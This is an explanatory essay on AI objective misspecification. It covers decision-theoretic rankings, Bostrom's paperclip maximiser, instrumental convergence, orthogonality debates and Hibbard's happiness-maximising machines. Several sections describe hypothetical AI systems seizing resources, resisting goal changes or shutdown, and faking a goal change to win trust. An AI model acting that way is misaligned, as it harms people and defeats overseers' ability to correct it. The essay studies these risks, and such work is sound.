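# Paperclip maximisers, happy-human maximisers and underspecified AI objectives

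## Objectives as rankings of world-states

The paperclip maximiser and the happy-human maximiser are thought experiments about artificial intelligence. In the first, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, a very capable AI system aims only to produce as many paperclips as possible, and it eventually turns everything within its reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. In the second, the system aims to make humans as happy as possible, which sounds far kinder, but it fills the world with people in permanent artificial bliss, an outcome hardly anyone would choose. Writers on AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, use both cases to argue that an aim can give sensible results in ordinary circumstances but terrible ones when a powerful system pursues it as far as possible.

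Both stories require only that the system and its designers rank some possible futures differently, where nobody has thought to compare those futures. The machine need not be malicious or broken. Decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices should be consistent with its beliefs and preferences, provides the vocabulary for stating this exactly.

### Worlds, rankings and numbers

A *world-state* is a complete way the world could be, as far as it matters to the objective under discussion. It has to be complete because preferences are stable only if the description includes everything the agent cares about. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics, gives the example of choosing between a cup of coffee and a bottle of beer, where a person's preference depends on the hour, the weather and what there is to eat. The description may also need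 to include the past. If an agent cares whether people kept their promises, then two worlds with identical contents but different histories are different world-states.

An *objective* is whatever ranks world-states as better or worse for a system. Decision theorists usually require this ranking to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, of any two worlds, one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, C is at least as good as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents the usual defence of transitivity, the "money pump". An agent that would swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a small sum to swap C for A would like each trade but end up with what it started with and less money. Completeness is harder to defend. The same entry questions whether a rational agent must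 be able to compare a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people reach the age of sixty.

When a ranking of finitely many worlds meets both conditions, we can always give each world a number so that better worlds get higher numbers and equally good worlds get equal ones. This assignment is called a *utility function*. The name is misleading because utility in this sense is neither pleasure nor usefulness, and no agent can collect it. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, an agent called Jill writes her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines, and then numbers the lines. Any numbers work as long as higher lines get higher numbers, so numbering four worlds 1, 2, 3 and 4 encodes the same ranking as numbering them 1, 2, 3 and 100.

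Four invented worlds are enough to show most of what matters about treating objectives as rankings. Suppose a designer values paperclips and happy people, but also puts great weight on autonomy, meaning people's control over their own lives.

| World | Paperclips | People | Average happiness (0 to 10) | Autonomy | Total happiness | Rank by paperclips | Rank by total happiness | Designer's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
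| A: today | 1 unit | 8 billion | 6 | high | 48 billion | joint 3rd | 3rd | 2nd |
| B: flourishing | 2 units | 10 billion | 8 | high | 80 billion | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| C: sedated | 1 unit | 50 billion | 10 | none | 500 billion | joint 3rd | 1st | 3rd |
| D: all paperclips | as many as matter allows | none | none | none | 0 | 1st | 4th | 4th |

Total happiness is average happiness multiplied by the number of people. This definition assumes a common scale for adding different people's happiness together, which utility theory alone does not provide. It also ignores rival measures of happiness.

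A *maximiser* is an agent that picks whichever available option scores highest on its objective. The *optimal outcome* is the attainable world-state that the objective ranks highest, or the s in S for which u(s) is greatest, where S is the set of attainable worlds and u is the utility function. The optimal outcome is D for the paperclip count, C for total happiness and B for the designer. If there are infinitely many attainable worlds, there may be no best one, since a further paperclip might always be possible, and the maximiser can then only keep raising its score without end. An agent can be a maximiser whatever it wants, so a saint who has a consistent ranking and always acts on it is also one.

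### When outcomes are uncertain

An agent can rarely be certain which world its choice will produce. Suppose a system can either leave the world at A or take a gamble with even odds of B and D. The designer's ranking, B over A over C over D, does not settle which option she would prefer. Under the standard rule, an agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results to get the option's *expected utility*. If the utilities are D = 1, C = 2, A = 3 and B = 4, the gamble is worth (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, less than the 3 for staying at A. Raising B from 4 to 100 leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the gamble worth 50.5, so a maximiser with these numbers would accept an even chance that the human race is lost.

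When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, and the designer has to state preferences between gambles to fix them. The method goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The designer assigns 0 to the worst world, D, and 1 to the best, B. She then decides what chance of B, with D as the alternative, would make her indifferent between the gamble and the certainty of A. If she would need a chance of 0.999, A has a utility of 0.999. A more reckless designer could rank the four worlds identically but need a chance of only 0.6, which would give A a utility of 0.6.

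Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over gambles fit the expected-utility rule exactly when they meet four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that whenever one world ranks between two others, some gamble between the outer two is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence requires that the choice between two gambles not depend on what they have in common. The resulting utility function is fixed except for its zero point and its unit, like temperature on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Replacing u by au + b, with a positive, is called a positive affine rescaling. It multiplies every expected utility by a and adds b, so the options stay in order. Any other stretching of the numbers changes some choice between gambles. People often break the independence condition in experiments, and philosophers still argue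 over whether that makes them irrational, so writing a human designer's values as a utility function is an idealisation.

The distinction matters for the paperclip case. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, a reference entry from the AI safety community, defines the agent's utility as linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts. Linearity is an extra assumption beyond wanting more paperclips. For paperclips that last equally long, it makes the agent indifferent between a million for certain and an even chance of two million or none, whereas an agent whose utility was the square root of the number would take the certain million. Both agents would rank known outcomes in the same order. But if D held a trillion units, the linear agent would give up the two units of B for any chance of D better than two in a trillion, even if it would otherwise end up with no paperclips.

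A utility scale also has no natural zero, so no outcome has "no value" in an absolute sense. Measuring how much is lost in a bad outcome requires two other worlds for comparison. The table's designer might place C at 0.01 of the way from D to B, or at 0.9, as long as A comes above it. Her ranking shows that a happiness maximiser would disappoint her, but not how badly.

### Agreement on familiar worlds

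All three objectives rank B above A, but this is the only one of the table's six pairs on which they all agree. A tester who offered each maximiser only this choice, between today's world and the flourishing one, would get the same answer three times and might reasonably feel reassured.

Total happiness agrees with the designer more often than that single pair suggests. It matches her verdict on four of the six pairs and, like her, puts the paperclip world last. Both disagreements involve C, the world that total happiness ranks first. Because a maximiser acts only on the top of its ranking, a maximiser of total happiness would bring about C even though its ranking agrees with the designer's on most pairs.

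The point generalises. Let F be the set of familiar worlds, v the designer's utility function, and z any attainable world outside F. Define a second function u that equals v everywhere except at z, where it is one more than the highest value v takes anywhere. Then u and v agree on every comparison inside F, but the optimal outcome of u is z. So even complete agreement within F leaves open the possibility that any given attainable world outside F is the optimum. To guarantee the right optimum, the specified ranking only has to put the designer's best world above each of the others, which requires much less than agreement on every comparison. In the table that means three comparisons, B against A, C and D, but two of them involve worlds no one has seen.

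This proof shows that such functions exist, but not how common they are. It relies on a function with one absurd exception, which nobody would write in practice. The table partly addresses this objection, since counting paperclips and summing happiness are both short, natural rules without exceptions, and they still diverge. How often the objectives of real AI systems diverge is an empirical question.

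Measures that agree in ordinary cases can diverge mildly or severely in extreme ones. Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) begins with a mild case. Grip strength and arm strength are closely correlated, but the person with the strongest arm seldom has the strongest grip. That person will still have a very good grip, so choosing them for grip strength sacrifices little. Alexander argues that moral systems diverge more severely. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of robbing the poor, but one group's perfect universe may strike another as an abomination. He compares this to the San Francisco Bay Area's trains, where several lines share the track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, after which the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs,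 at opposite ends of the map. World D is also a case of severe divergence, since it is the best world by one ranking and the worst by the other two. The thought experiments depend on this severe kind, and a correlation between two measures in ordinary life is no evidence of whether they diverge mildly or severely in extreme cases.

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed set of attainable worlds, but changing that set can change what each maximiser chooses. If only A and B are attainable, all three maximisers choose B, which pleases the designer. If C is added, the happiness maximiser chooses C while the paperclip maximiser still chooses B. If D replaces C, the paperclip maximiser chooses D, with disastrous results, while the happiness maximiser chooses B. Which of these two objectives is safer therefore depends on what the system can bring about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang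 and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the objective and the attainable worlds separately. A utility function scores every combination of attributes, including impossible ones, and a separate constraint specifies which combinations are feasible. A system that gains skill or resources can therefore have a new optimal outcome even though its objective hasn't changed.

A system's behaviour also depends on which worlds it believes are attainable, which limits what an observer can learn from watching it. In an example from *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, although he would much rather elope with her. Someone who inferred his preferences from this choice alone would conclude that he preferred dying to eloping. Similarly, a system that steadily works towards B may rank B highest, or it may not have noticed that C and D are possible.

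### Intended and specified objectives

The designer's column in the table shows the *intended objective*, the ranking of outcomes that the designers would endorse. The *specified objective* is the one they wrote down or conveyed to the system through instructions or data. A *proxy* is a specified objective that stands in for the intended one and matches it only in part. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalise one common case, in which the human's utility depends on L attributes of the world and the proxy depends on only J of them, with J smaller than L. In the four-world table, the paperclip count depends on one attribute and total happiness depends on two. Neither depends on autonomy, the attribute that separates B from C in the designer's ranking.

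People have good reasons to use proxies, mainly that some things are easy to count and others are not. A specified objective can miss the intended one in several ways, from leaving a question open to answering it wrongly. The intended objective may also be incomplete. The table assumes that the designer can rank all four worlds, but Alexander doubts that his own values extend that far. He writes that his moral sense amounts to following the Red Line and the Green Line at once, and that every destination beyond the point where they separate repels him. A designer like him may have no settled ranking of the stranger worlds for a specification to match.

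### Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and Wiener's warning

In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, the god Bacchus offers King Midas a reward of his choosing, and Midas asks that whatever he touches turn to gold. He tries it on a twig, a stone, a clod of earth, some wheat and an apple, and is delighted. But when he sits down to eat, the bread hardens in his hand and the wine turns to liquid gold in his mouth. The ranking "gold is better" matched what he wanted for twigs and stones, but not for his meal. Modern retellings, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, have Midas starve to death. In Ovid's version, he begs for mercy and Bacchus sends him to wash the power away at the source of a river.

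In Goethe's 1797 ballad *Der Zauberlehrling*, a sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water for a bath. Each trip is what he wants until the tub is full, but then he finds that he has forgotten the word that stops the broom. He splits it with a hatchet, and both halves go on fetching water. The flood continues until his master returns and stops it.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, applied such tales to automation in a December 1959 lecture, published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He had in mind the checkers programs of the day, which could outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He wrote that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have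 stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might find a policy that wins on points but destroys the nation, if the rules for victory differ from what the country really wants. Wiener concluded that when a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to step in, they need to make sure beforehand that the purpose they give it is the one they actually want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

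In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) summarised the stories of the genie, the apprentice and Midas in one line: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." This describes Midas better than the apprentice. Midas wished for the wrong thing, and a god undid the wish. The apprentice got the water he wanted but had no way to stop it. Wiener's warning applies when both problems occur together, so that a process has a purpose that misses what people want and they cannot interrupt it. The bottle factory ruins its owner only because he finds out too late.

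## The paperclip maximiser

Nick Bostrom used paperclips twice in a short paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), about superintelligence, which he defined as a mind far superior to the ablest people at almost everything, including science, social skills and general wisdom. The first mention is in a list of ways such a machine would differ from earlier technology, where he warns against picturing it as a kind of person. A superintelligence might have the top goal of serving humanity and no wish to free itself. It might equally have a goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and resist any attempt to change it. Any other pointless goal would have served as well, and Bostrom does not attribute this one to anyone's mistake here. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, likewise reports that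 Bostrom devised the case to counter the habit of imagining these machines as clever maths nerds.

Bostrom returns to paperclips when he discusses what could go wrong. A selfish group might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves, or a well-meaning team of programmers might make a big mistake in designing its goals and produce a machine whose top goal is to make paperclips. It would turn the earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom doesn't say what the mistake was or what happens to the people on earth, and he mentions no factory owner or instruction. He then names a subtler risk, a "false utopia" that we might now judge desirable but in which things essential to human flourishing "have been irreversibly lost". People checking the machine's goals beforehand might miss this kind of error, though any of them would spot the one in the paperclip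 goal.

Two other claims in the paper explain why the error would be hard to undo. The first superintelligence might have no rivals, so it could bring about almost any outcome and block attempts to stop it. It would also have no reason to change its goal. An agent whose top goal is X would judge a switch to Y by its effect on X, and would reject the switch if it made X less likely. Bostrom sees this as good news because it means a machine that starts out friendly will stay friendly, but by the same reasoning, a paperclip maximiser would keep making paperclips. He still wanted people to build superintelligence, with great care and as soon as possible, partly because it could help against other dangers.

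### Factories and fixed targets

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* sets the scenario in a factory, where an AI manages production with the final goal of maximising the manufacture of paperclips. It converts the Earth and then ever larger chunks of the observable universe into paperclips. Bostrom calls this "infrastructure profusion", in which a system turns everything it can reach into means to its goal. He distinguishes it from "perverse instantiation", in which a system satisfies the wording of a goal in a way that defeats the programmers' intentions. For example, an AI told to make us smile paralyses our facial muscles into constant beaming smiles. The factory AI, by contrast, makes real paperclips, and the harm comes from how many it makes.

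Limiting the goal to a million paperclips would not make the agent stop, Bostrom argues, because a reasonable agent never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed. Counting the paperclips again therefore always has a slightly higher expected utility than stopping. Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if at least a million good paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, and that when it finishes it puts the chance of an error at ε. If a recount would find and repair an error with probability c, the first recount raises expected utility by εc. After n recounts, the next one adds εc(1 − c)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and c is 0.9, the first recount adds 0.0009 and the tenth adds a little less than one in a trillion. Each recount adds less than the one before, but still more than stopping, which adds nothing.

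This works only if checking has no downside for the agent. Bostrom had already described the problem in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), with a target of 32 paperclips and the condition that extra resources have no relevant downside for the agent. In the example above, if every recount carried a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining a finished batch, the agent would stop after six. The risk of provoking people into a fight could also deter it, at least until it was strong enough not to care. A deadline helps too. If only the paperclips that exist at midnight count, nothing the agent does afterwards can change its score, so it has no reason to seize anything after that (though no reason to switch itself off either). Bostrom also allows for goals that penalise wide-ranging effects on the world. His point is that capping the number of paperclips doesn't limit how much effort the agent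 puts into making sure of them.

### The argument in premises

The story contains an argument with four premises:

1. **Possibility.** A highly capable agent can have the number of paperclips as its final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake.
2. **Maximisation.** The agent chooses whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips.
3. **Resources.** It can make more paperclips by using the land, energy and matter that people need, including the matter in their bodies.
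4. **Power.** It can take these resources whatever people do to stop it.

If all four premises hold, the agent takes the resources and people lose them. Showing that anyone will ever build such an agent would require another premise, about how AI systems acquire their goals.

Different uses of the story rely on different premises. Bostrom first mentions paperclips in 2003 to show that a machine's motives need not resemble ours, which requires only the possibility premise. His design-mistake version needs all four premises and depends heavily on power. In the previous section's four-world example, power makes world D, where everything is paperclips, achievable. The version with a fixed target relies mainly on maximisation, because an agent content with 99.9 per cent certainty would stop counting. In a retelling in the magazine Vice, people ask a superintelligence, perhaps one they built to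 run their paperclip factory, for as many paperclips as possible. This version emphasises resources, because its point is that the machine would have "instrumental reasons" to harm people.

### Instrumental convergence

The resources premise is close to obvious for paperclips, because they are made of matter. In 2012 Bostrom defended a much broader claim, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some means are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent can do more for its goal later if it survives and still has that goal, so it has reason to preserve itself and to keep the goal from being changed. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources are useful for similar reasons.

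A machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would have no use for matter itself, but it could turn matter into computers. Bostrom argues that in many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats to itself. He notes that human beings might be threats and are certainly physical resources. The machine might work peacefully alongside people until it expected to calculate more digits without them, and then turn against them.

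Bostrom qualified the thesis, noting that expansion may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks easy ways to gather resources or faces rivals of similar strength. He made a stronger claim in an interview, the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, where he said that most final goals an artificial agent might have would lead to the destruction of humanity if the agent were capable enough to achieve them fully.

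Other philosophers doubt that the thesis supports such strong conclusions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises the thesis using decision theory and finds some truth in it. But he also finds that its predictions are limited, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing a good deal about its goals. The predictions are firmer for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the informal arguments and a family of theorems, including one by Alexander Turner and colleagues. He argues that none of them supports a version of the thesis strong enough to show that power-seeking AI threatens human existence.

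Neither criticism does much to weaken the paperclip maximiser example, because the story gives the system a goal of making unlimited physical objects and puts it close to absolute power. Both are stronger objections to treating the example as typical, because a system with a modest goal, or with little chance of overpowering anyone, may have no use for most of what the paperclip maximiser takes.

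### A definite goal and an unclear order

The paperclip maximiser's goal is complete once "paperclip" has an exact definition, although people often call it underspecified because its programmers forgot to mention human life. The number of paperclips determines how any two worlds rank, so two worlds with equally many paperclips rank equally even if one is full of people and the other is empty. A utility function that never refers to people therefore still implies that what happens to them makes no difference. The objective is *misspecified* because the designers would reject that implication.

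*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) retells the paperclip maximiser case with a company that automates its production because paperclips bring in its income and satisfy its customers. If the owner of such a company tells a machine to "make as many paperclips as you can", she presumably wants no more than she can sell, made from wire she has paid for, without being sued by the neighbours. But she hasn't stated those limits. Her words fit a ranking of outcomes that puts profit first and favours more paperclips only up to the limits of demand. They also fit one that favours more paperclips up to the limits of the law, and one that favours more without limit. Her order alone doesn't determine which ranking the machine should use, so the objective is *underspecified*.

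The story is about underspecification only if the machine treats its order as evidence of what the owner wants, evidence it could interpret well or badly. In Bostrom's 2014 version, making as many paperclips as possible is itself the AI's final goal. Such a machine might understand that the owner would be horrified, but its goal gives it no reason to care.

The word "paperclip" is itself underspecified. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether staples count, or C-clamps, or paperclips that are 20 nanometres long, too flimsy to survive their first use, or in a simulated world. The answers affect what a machine trying to make as many paperclips as possible would do. If a paperclip must have a realistic chance of being useful, a world with no paper and nobody to clip it contains no paperclips, and a paperclip maximiser is much less threatening.

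### The squiggle maximiser

A later version of the story drops the implausible premise that someone would give a superintelligence the goal of making paperclips. The wiki of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where AI safety researchers publish and argue, now lists the case as *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. In this version, the machine's makers give it some other goal, but its internal processes converge on filling the universe with molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips, a goal that looks completely arbitrary to humans. In this report's terms, its objective is *mislearned*, because training produced a goal that differs from the specified one.

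The wiki's editors attribute this reading to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. The edit history on LessWrong shows that they credited the idea first to Bostrom's 2003 paper, then to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky in about 2003, and then to a mailing list post by Yudkowsky. They also first stated as fact that a mislearned goal was the original lesson, but now write that Yudkowsky "has since stated" this. Whatever Yudkowsky intended, Bostrom's published version fits the other reading better, because in it the problem comes from a mistake programmers made in designing the goal system.

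The two versions call for different remedies. Designers who wrote down the wrong goal could in principle write a better one, but even a perfect specification might not help if training a highly capable system can produce a goal unrelated to the one its makers specified. Unlike the 2003 argument, the squiggle version assumes that training can do this. The story illustrates the assumption but offers no evidence for it.

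### Intelligence and goals

In every version, a machine clever enough to take over the world devotes itself to something worthless. Bostrom defends this possibility in his 2012 paper with the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, so an agent that searches better has no particular reason to adopt a nobler one. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that may lack the memory for a complicated goal, or a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

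Many people first respond that so intelligent a machine would surely notice that paperclips don't matter. Müller and Cannon developed this response into an objection in 2021, which Häggström (2021) sets out and answers in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Müller and Cannon hold that the argument for danger from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The machine that escapes human control has general intelligence, which covers every domain, including ethics, while the machine that could have any goal has only instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve its goals. In their view, a machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and would see that killing everyone for paperclips is wrong.

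Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but argues that it would judge them by the goals it already has. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would yield. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't rise above this narrow view, Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it came across something worthier.

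That answer is correct by definition for agents that make every choice to serve one fixed goal, but a highly intelligent system may not be built that way. Bostrom made the same reservation in 2003. He applied his argument about stable goals to a machine with "a clearly identified top goal" and remarked that humans, with their competing drives and ideals, might not have one.

A moral realist, who thinks that some acts are wrong whatever anyone wants, can take the objection further. If turning people into paperclips is in fact wrong, a superintelligence ought to be able to discover that. But the discovery would protect people only if it also changed what the machine did, which is doubtful. Häggström considers moral terms whose meanings don't depend on the machine's goal, so that "bad" might mean "breaks more of the Ten Commandments". A machine built to win at the board game Go could accept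 that an action was bad in this sense and take it anyway, because keeping the commandments is not one of its goals.

Even if moral knowledge always motivates those who fully grasp it, Bostrom argues, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp it fully. He compares such a machine to a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a twinge on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could be very good at getting what he wants.

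This reply depends on a narrow sense of intelligence, which fits poorly with Bostrom's 2003 definition of superintelligence, because that definition included general wisdom. If wisdom and good motives always occurred together, a machine without good motives would also lack wisdom and would not meet the definition. But it could still invent weapons and outwit its opponents, which is all the paperclip story requires. Häggström thinks the argument for taking the danger seriously still holds, but he leaves some questions about moral realism unsettled.

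### Petersen's ethical superintelligence

Petersen argues, without appealing to moral facts, that a superintelligence might well turn out ethical. He starts from the vagueness of "paperclip". Nobody could program in every answer about what counts as one, so a machine with a goal of any complexity has to learn what its goal is. The apparent problem is that whatever standard the machine used to correct its goal would seem to be its real goal. Petersen answers that the machine seeks coherence, adjusting its goals and beliefs until they fit together and treating none of them as beyond revision.

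An agent's plans have to fit the goals of its future selves, or it will work against itself. But software can split and copy itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a separate descendant. Petersen therefore extends the demand for coherence to descendants, and also to predecessors, who include the human designers. The machine can work out why they would want paperclips, so it aims to make useful ones. Even if its designer was a mad scientist plotting revenge on an office supply store, there is no sharp line between her goals and other people's, so the machine ends up looking for the best fit among everybody's goals. Petersen thinks this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

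The backward step is the hardest to accept. A woman may know exactly why her parents wanted her to become a doctor and still become a carpenter without being incoherent. Petersen mentions that a Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering could be perfectly coherent, and he relies on the blurred boundaries between agents to rule out such a machine. But a Caligula who doubted that he was sharply distinct from his victims might care less about his own suffering too.

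Petersen gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, because the argument needs many plausible claims to all be true. He also makes an exception for simple goals that don't have to be learned. Someone might define a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and the goal of maximising the number of such objects might be enough to drive a superintelligence. He is inclined to doubt this, but writes that if it is so, "we would still be in serious trouble." His argument therefore concerns how likely a paperclip maximiser is, and doesn't settle whether one could exist.

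### An agent that rewrites its own goal

A paperclip maximiser would sometimes have a reason to stop being one. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine one of roughly human intelligence that expects its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would see that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires, and later makes its code easier for people to check. As an invented example, suppose the original would make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips if left running, but has only a one-in-ten chance of being left running, while the rewritten version would certainly be left running and would make 400 tonnes. The rewrite raises expected output from 100 tonnes to 400,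 so the change serves its original goal.

Häggström's 2021 paper has a blunter example. A stronger AI that cares about ecosystems captures the paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip it can find, unless the paperclip maximiser adopts its captor's goal. If it agrees, its captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise. The paperclip maximiser agrees because it calculates that this will result in more paperclips than refusing.

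Miller and colleagues treat such cases as counterexamples to a strong orthogonality thesis, on which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible with any environment. They do not reject a weaker thesis, on which almost every pairing is compatible with some environment. For a machine to benefit from changing its goal, other agents' behaviour usually has to matter to it, and those agents have to be able to see at least part of the change. Neither incentive applies to a machine far more powerful than anyone else, like the one in the paperclip story, and Miller and colleagues accept that the full thesis holds in that case.

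The cases suggest that a machine that had to bargain while gaining power might end up with a different goal. It is unclear how reassuring this is. The machine would serve its old goal even better by faking the change, if it could, and the people watching it would know that. Bargaining also doesn't favour human welfare in particular. Miller and colleagues expect that among many evenly matched machines struggling to survive, goals would converge on whatever best influences the other machines.

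### Possible agents and trained ones

None of these objections shows that a paperclip maximiser is impossible, but possibility is a weak claim. In a note to his 2012 paper, Bostrom explains that the orthogonality thesis concerns logical possibility. It does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, would be easy in practice. He also suggests in the paper that a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build in than human-like values. This engineering claim makes most sense if programmers write the goal directly in code. Petersen's questions about staples make it less certain, and it is less certain still for language models, which pick up human concerns from the vast amounts of human writing they learn from.

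*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, concluding that orthogonality does not apply to language models because they select answers that are likely to satisfy their users. If asked how to produce paperclips as efficiently as possible, even a hugely intelligent model would gather the relevant knowledge, perhaps investigate new molecular techniques for making cheap, strong materials, and write a sensible plan. Nothing in its training would make destroying humanity a plausible next step, except perhaps what it had read about Bostrom's thought experiment. On this account, a model chooses intermediate steps because they are plausible, not because they maximise an overall utility function.

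This objection does not refute Bostrom's claim, because facts about one way of training a system cannot show that other combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. It is a better objection to the maximisation premise, because a system that favours plausible steps is not searching for the highest-scoring world. But developers also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which reinforces whatever steps led to success, including ones no user would have thought of. Finding out how far such training produces maximisers requires studying real systems.

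*Informal Safety Guarantees* takes the opposite view of what training is likely to do. It grants that we shouldn't expect someone to build a thing just because it can be built, but argues that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network bit by bit to reduce its errors, could converge on goals that threaten human existence even when the task is only to predict the next word. The paperclip story isn't evidence for either position, because Bostrom stipulated his machine's goal.

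## The happy-human maximiser

Making paperclips is obviously the wrong purpose for a machine that could remake the world. A mistake is harder to spot when the goal is to make people happy. In ordinary life that goal calls for curing diseases, ending wars and keeping lonely people company, which a kind designer would want anyway, so she could watch the machine for years without noticing anything wrong. Bostrom's "false utopia" is a danger of this sort. The goal is also harder to criticise, because once the machine has filled the world with blissful people, a critic has to explain what is wrong with that, and a few philosophers would see nothing wrong with it.

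### Hibbard's loving machines

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, seriously proposed a goal of this kind in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column for computer graphics specialists. He predicted that within about a hundred years people would build intelligent machines, and soon afterwards machines far cleverer than themselves that could talk with billions of people at once. He doubted that rules such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human, could keep such machines safe. He thought rules were always ambiguous, and feared "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give the machines emotions instead, above all unconditional love for all humans, by which he meant wanting us to be happy and prosper.

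Hibbard proposed that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex ones, as the values that guide their learning. The complex machines would tend to repeat actions that were followed by people becoming happy and avoid actions that made them unhappy. He also wanted the machines to learn to predict future happiness, health and wealth, and to treat those predictions as rewards. Without something like this, a machine might learn to hand out sweets, because they please people immediately, and never vaccinate anyone, because injections hurt.

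Hibbard saw several ways for this to go wrong. A machine that wanted our company might force it on us, so he suggested rewarding it only when we wanted to be with it. He thought it very dangerous to give a machine any values in its own interest. He also warned against reducing its values to a single number such as average human happiness, which might reward it for the deaths of unhappy people. For example, if nine people have a happiness of 8 and one has a happiness of 2, the average is 7.4, and it rises to 8 if the unhappy person dies. Hibbard's model was a mother, who "values each child and focuses her energy where it is needed". He did not explain how to turn that into a reward signal, and a machine that learns from rewards still has to decide what to do when helping one person harms another.

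### A galaxy of smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky took Hibbard's column as an example of a technical failure, in which a system faithfully runs its code but the code doesn't do what its programmers think. In a 2008 book chapter, he imagined a neural network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. If a superintelligence took its values from that network, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes the chapter at length.

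The scenario depends on the machine gaining new abilities. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves well and its designers gain confidence in their method. Once it can build things molecule by molecule, it can make whatever its detector classifies as a smile out of any matter it can reach. Yudkowsky (2015) retells the story this way in *The Value Loading Problem* and stresses that the early good behaviour looks like experimental confirmation.

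The machine would make tiny molecular smiley faces only if its detector accepted them. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that training cannot rule this out. Suppose the training set contains three smiles as positive examples, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. The designers want the machine to learn a concept that covers human smiles and excludes molecular smiley faces, but it could learn one that covers both. Both concepts classify every picture in the training set the same way, because none of the pictures shows a molecular smiley face.

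A larger training set helps less than one might expect. A 256 × 256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are M = 2^65,536 possible images. Each way of dividing these images into smiles and non-smiles is a possible concept, so there are 2^M concepts. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts. A million labels leave 2^(M − 1,000,000), and exactly half of these classify any given unlabelled image as a smile. No learner picks concepts at random, so this does not make the smiley faces likely. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, the outcome depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some concepts that fit its data over others.

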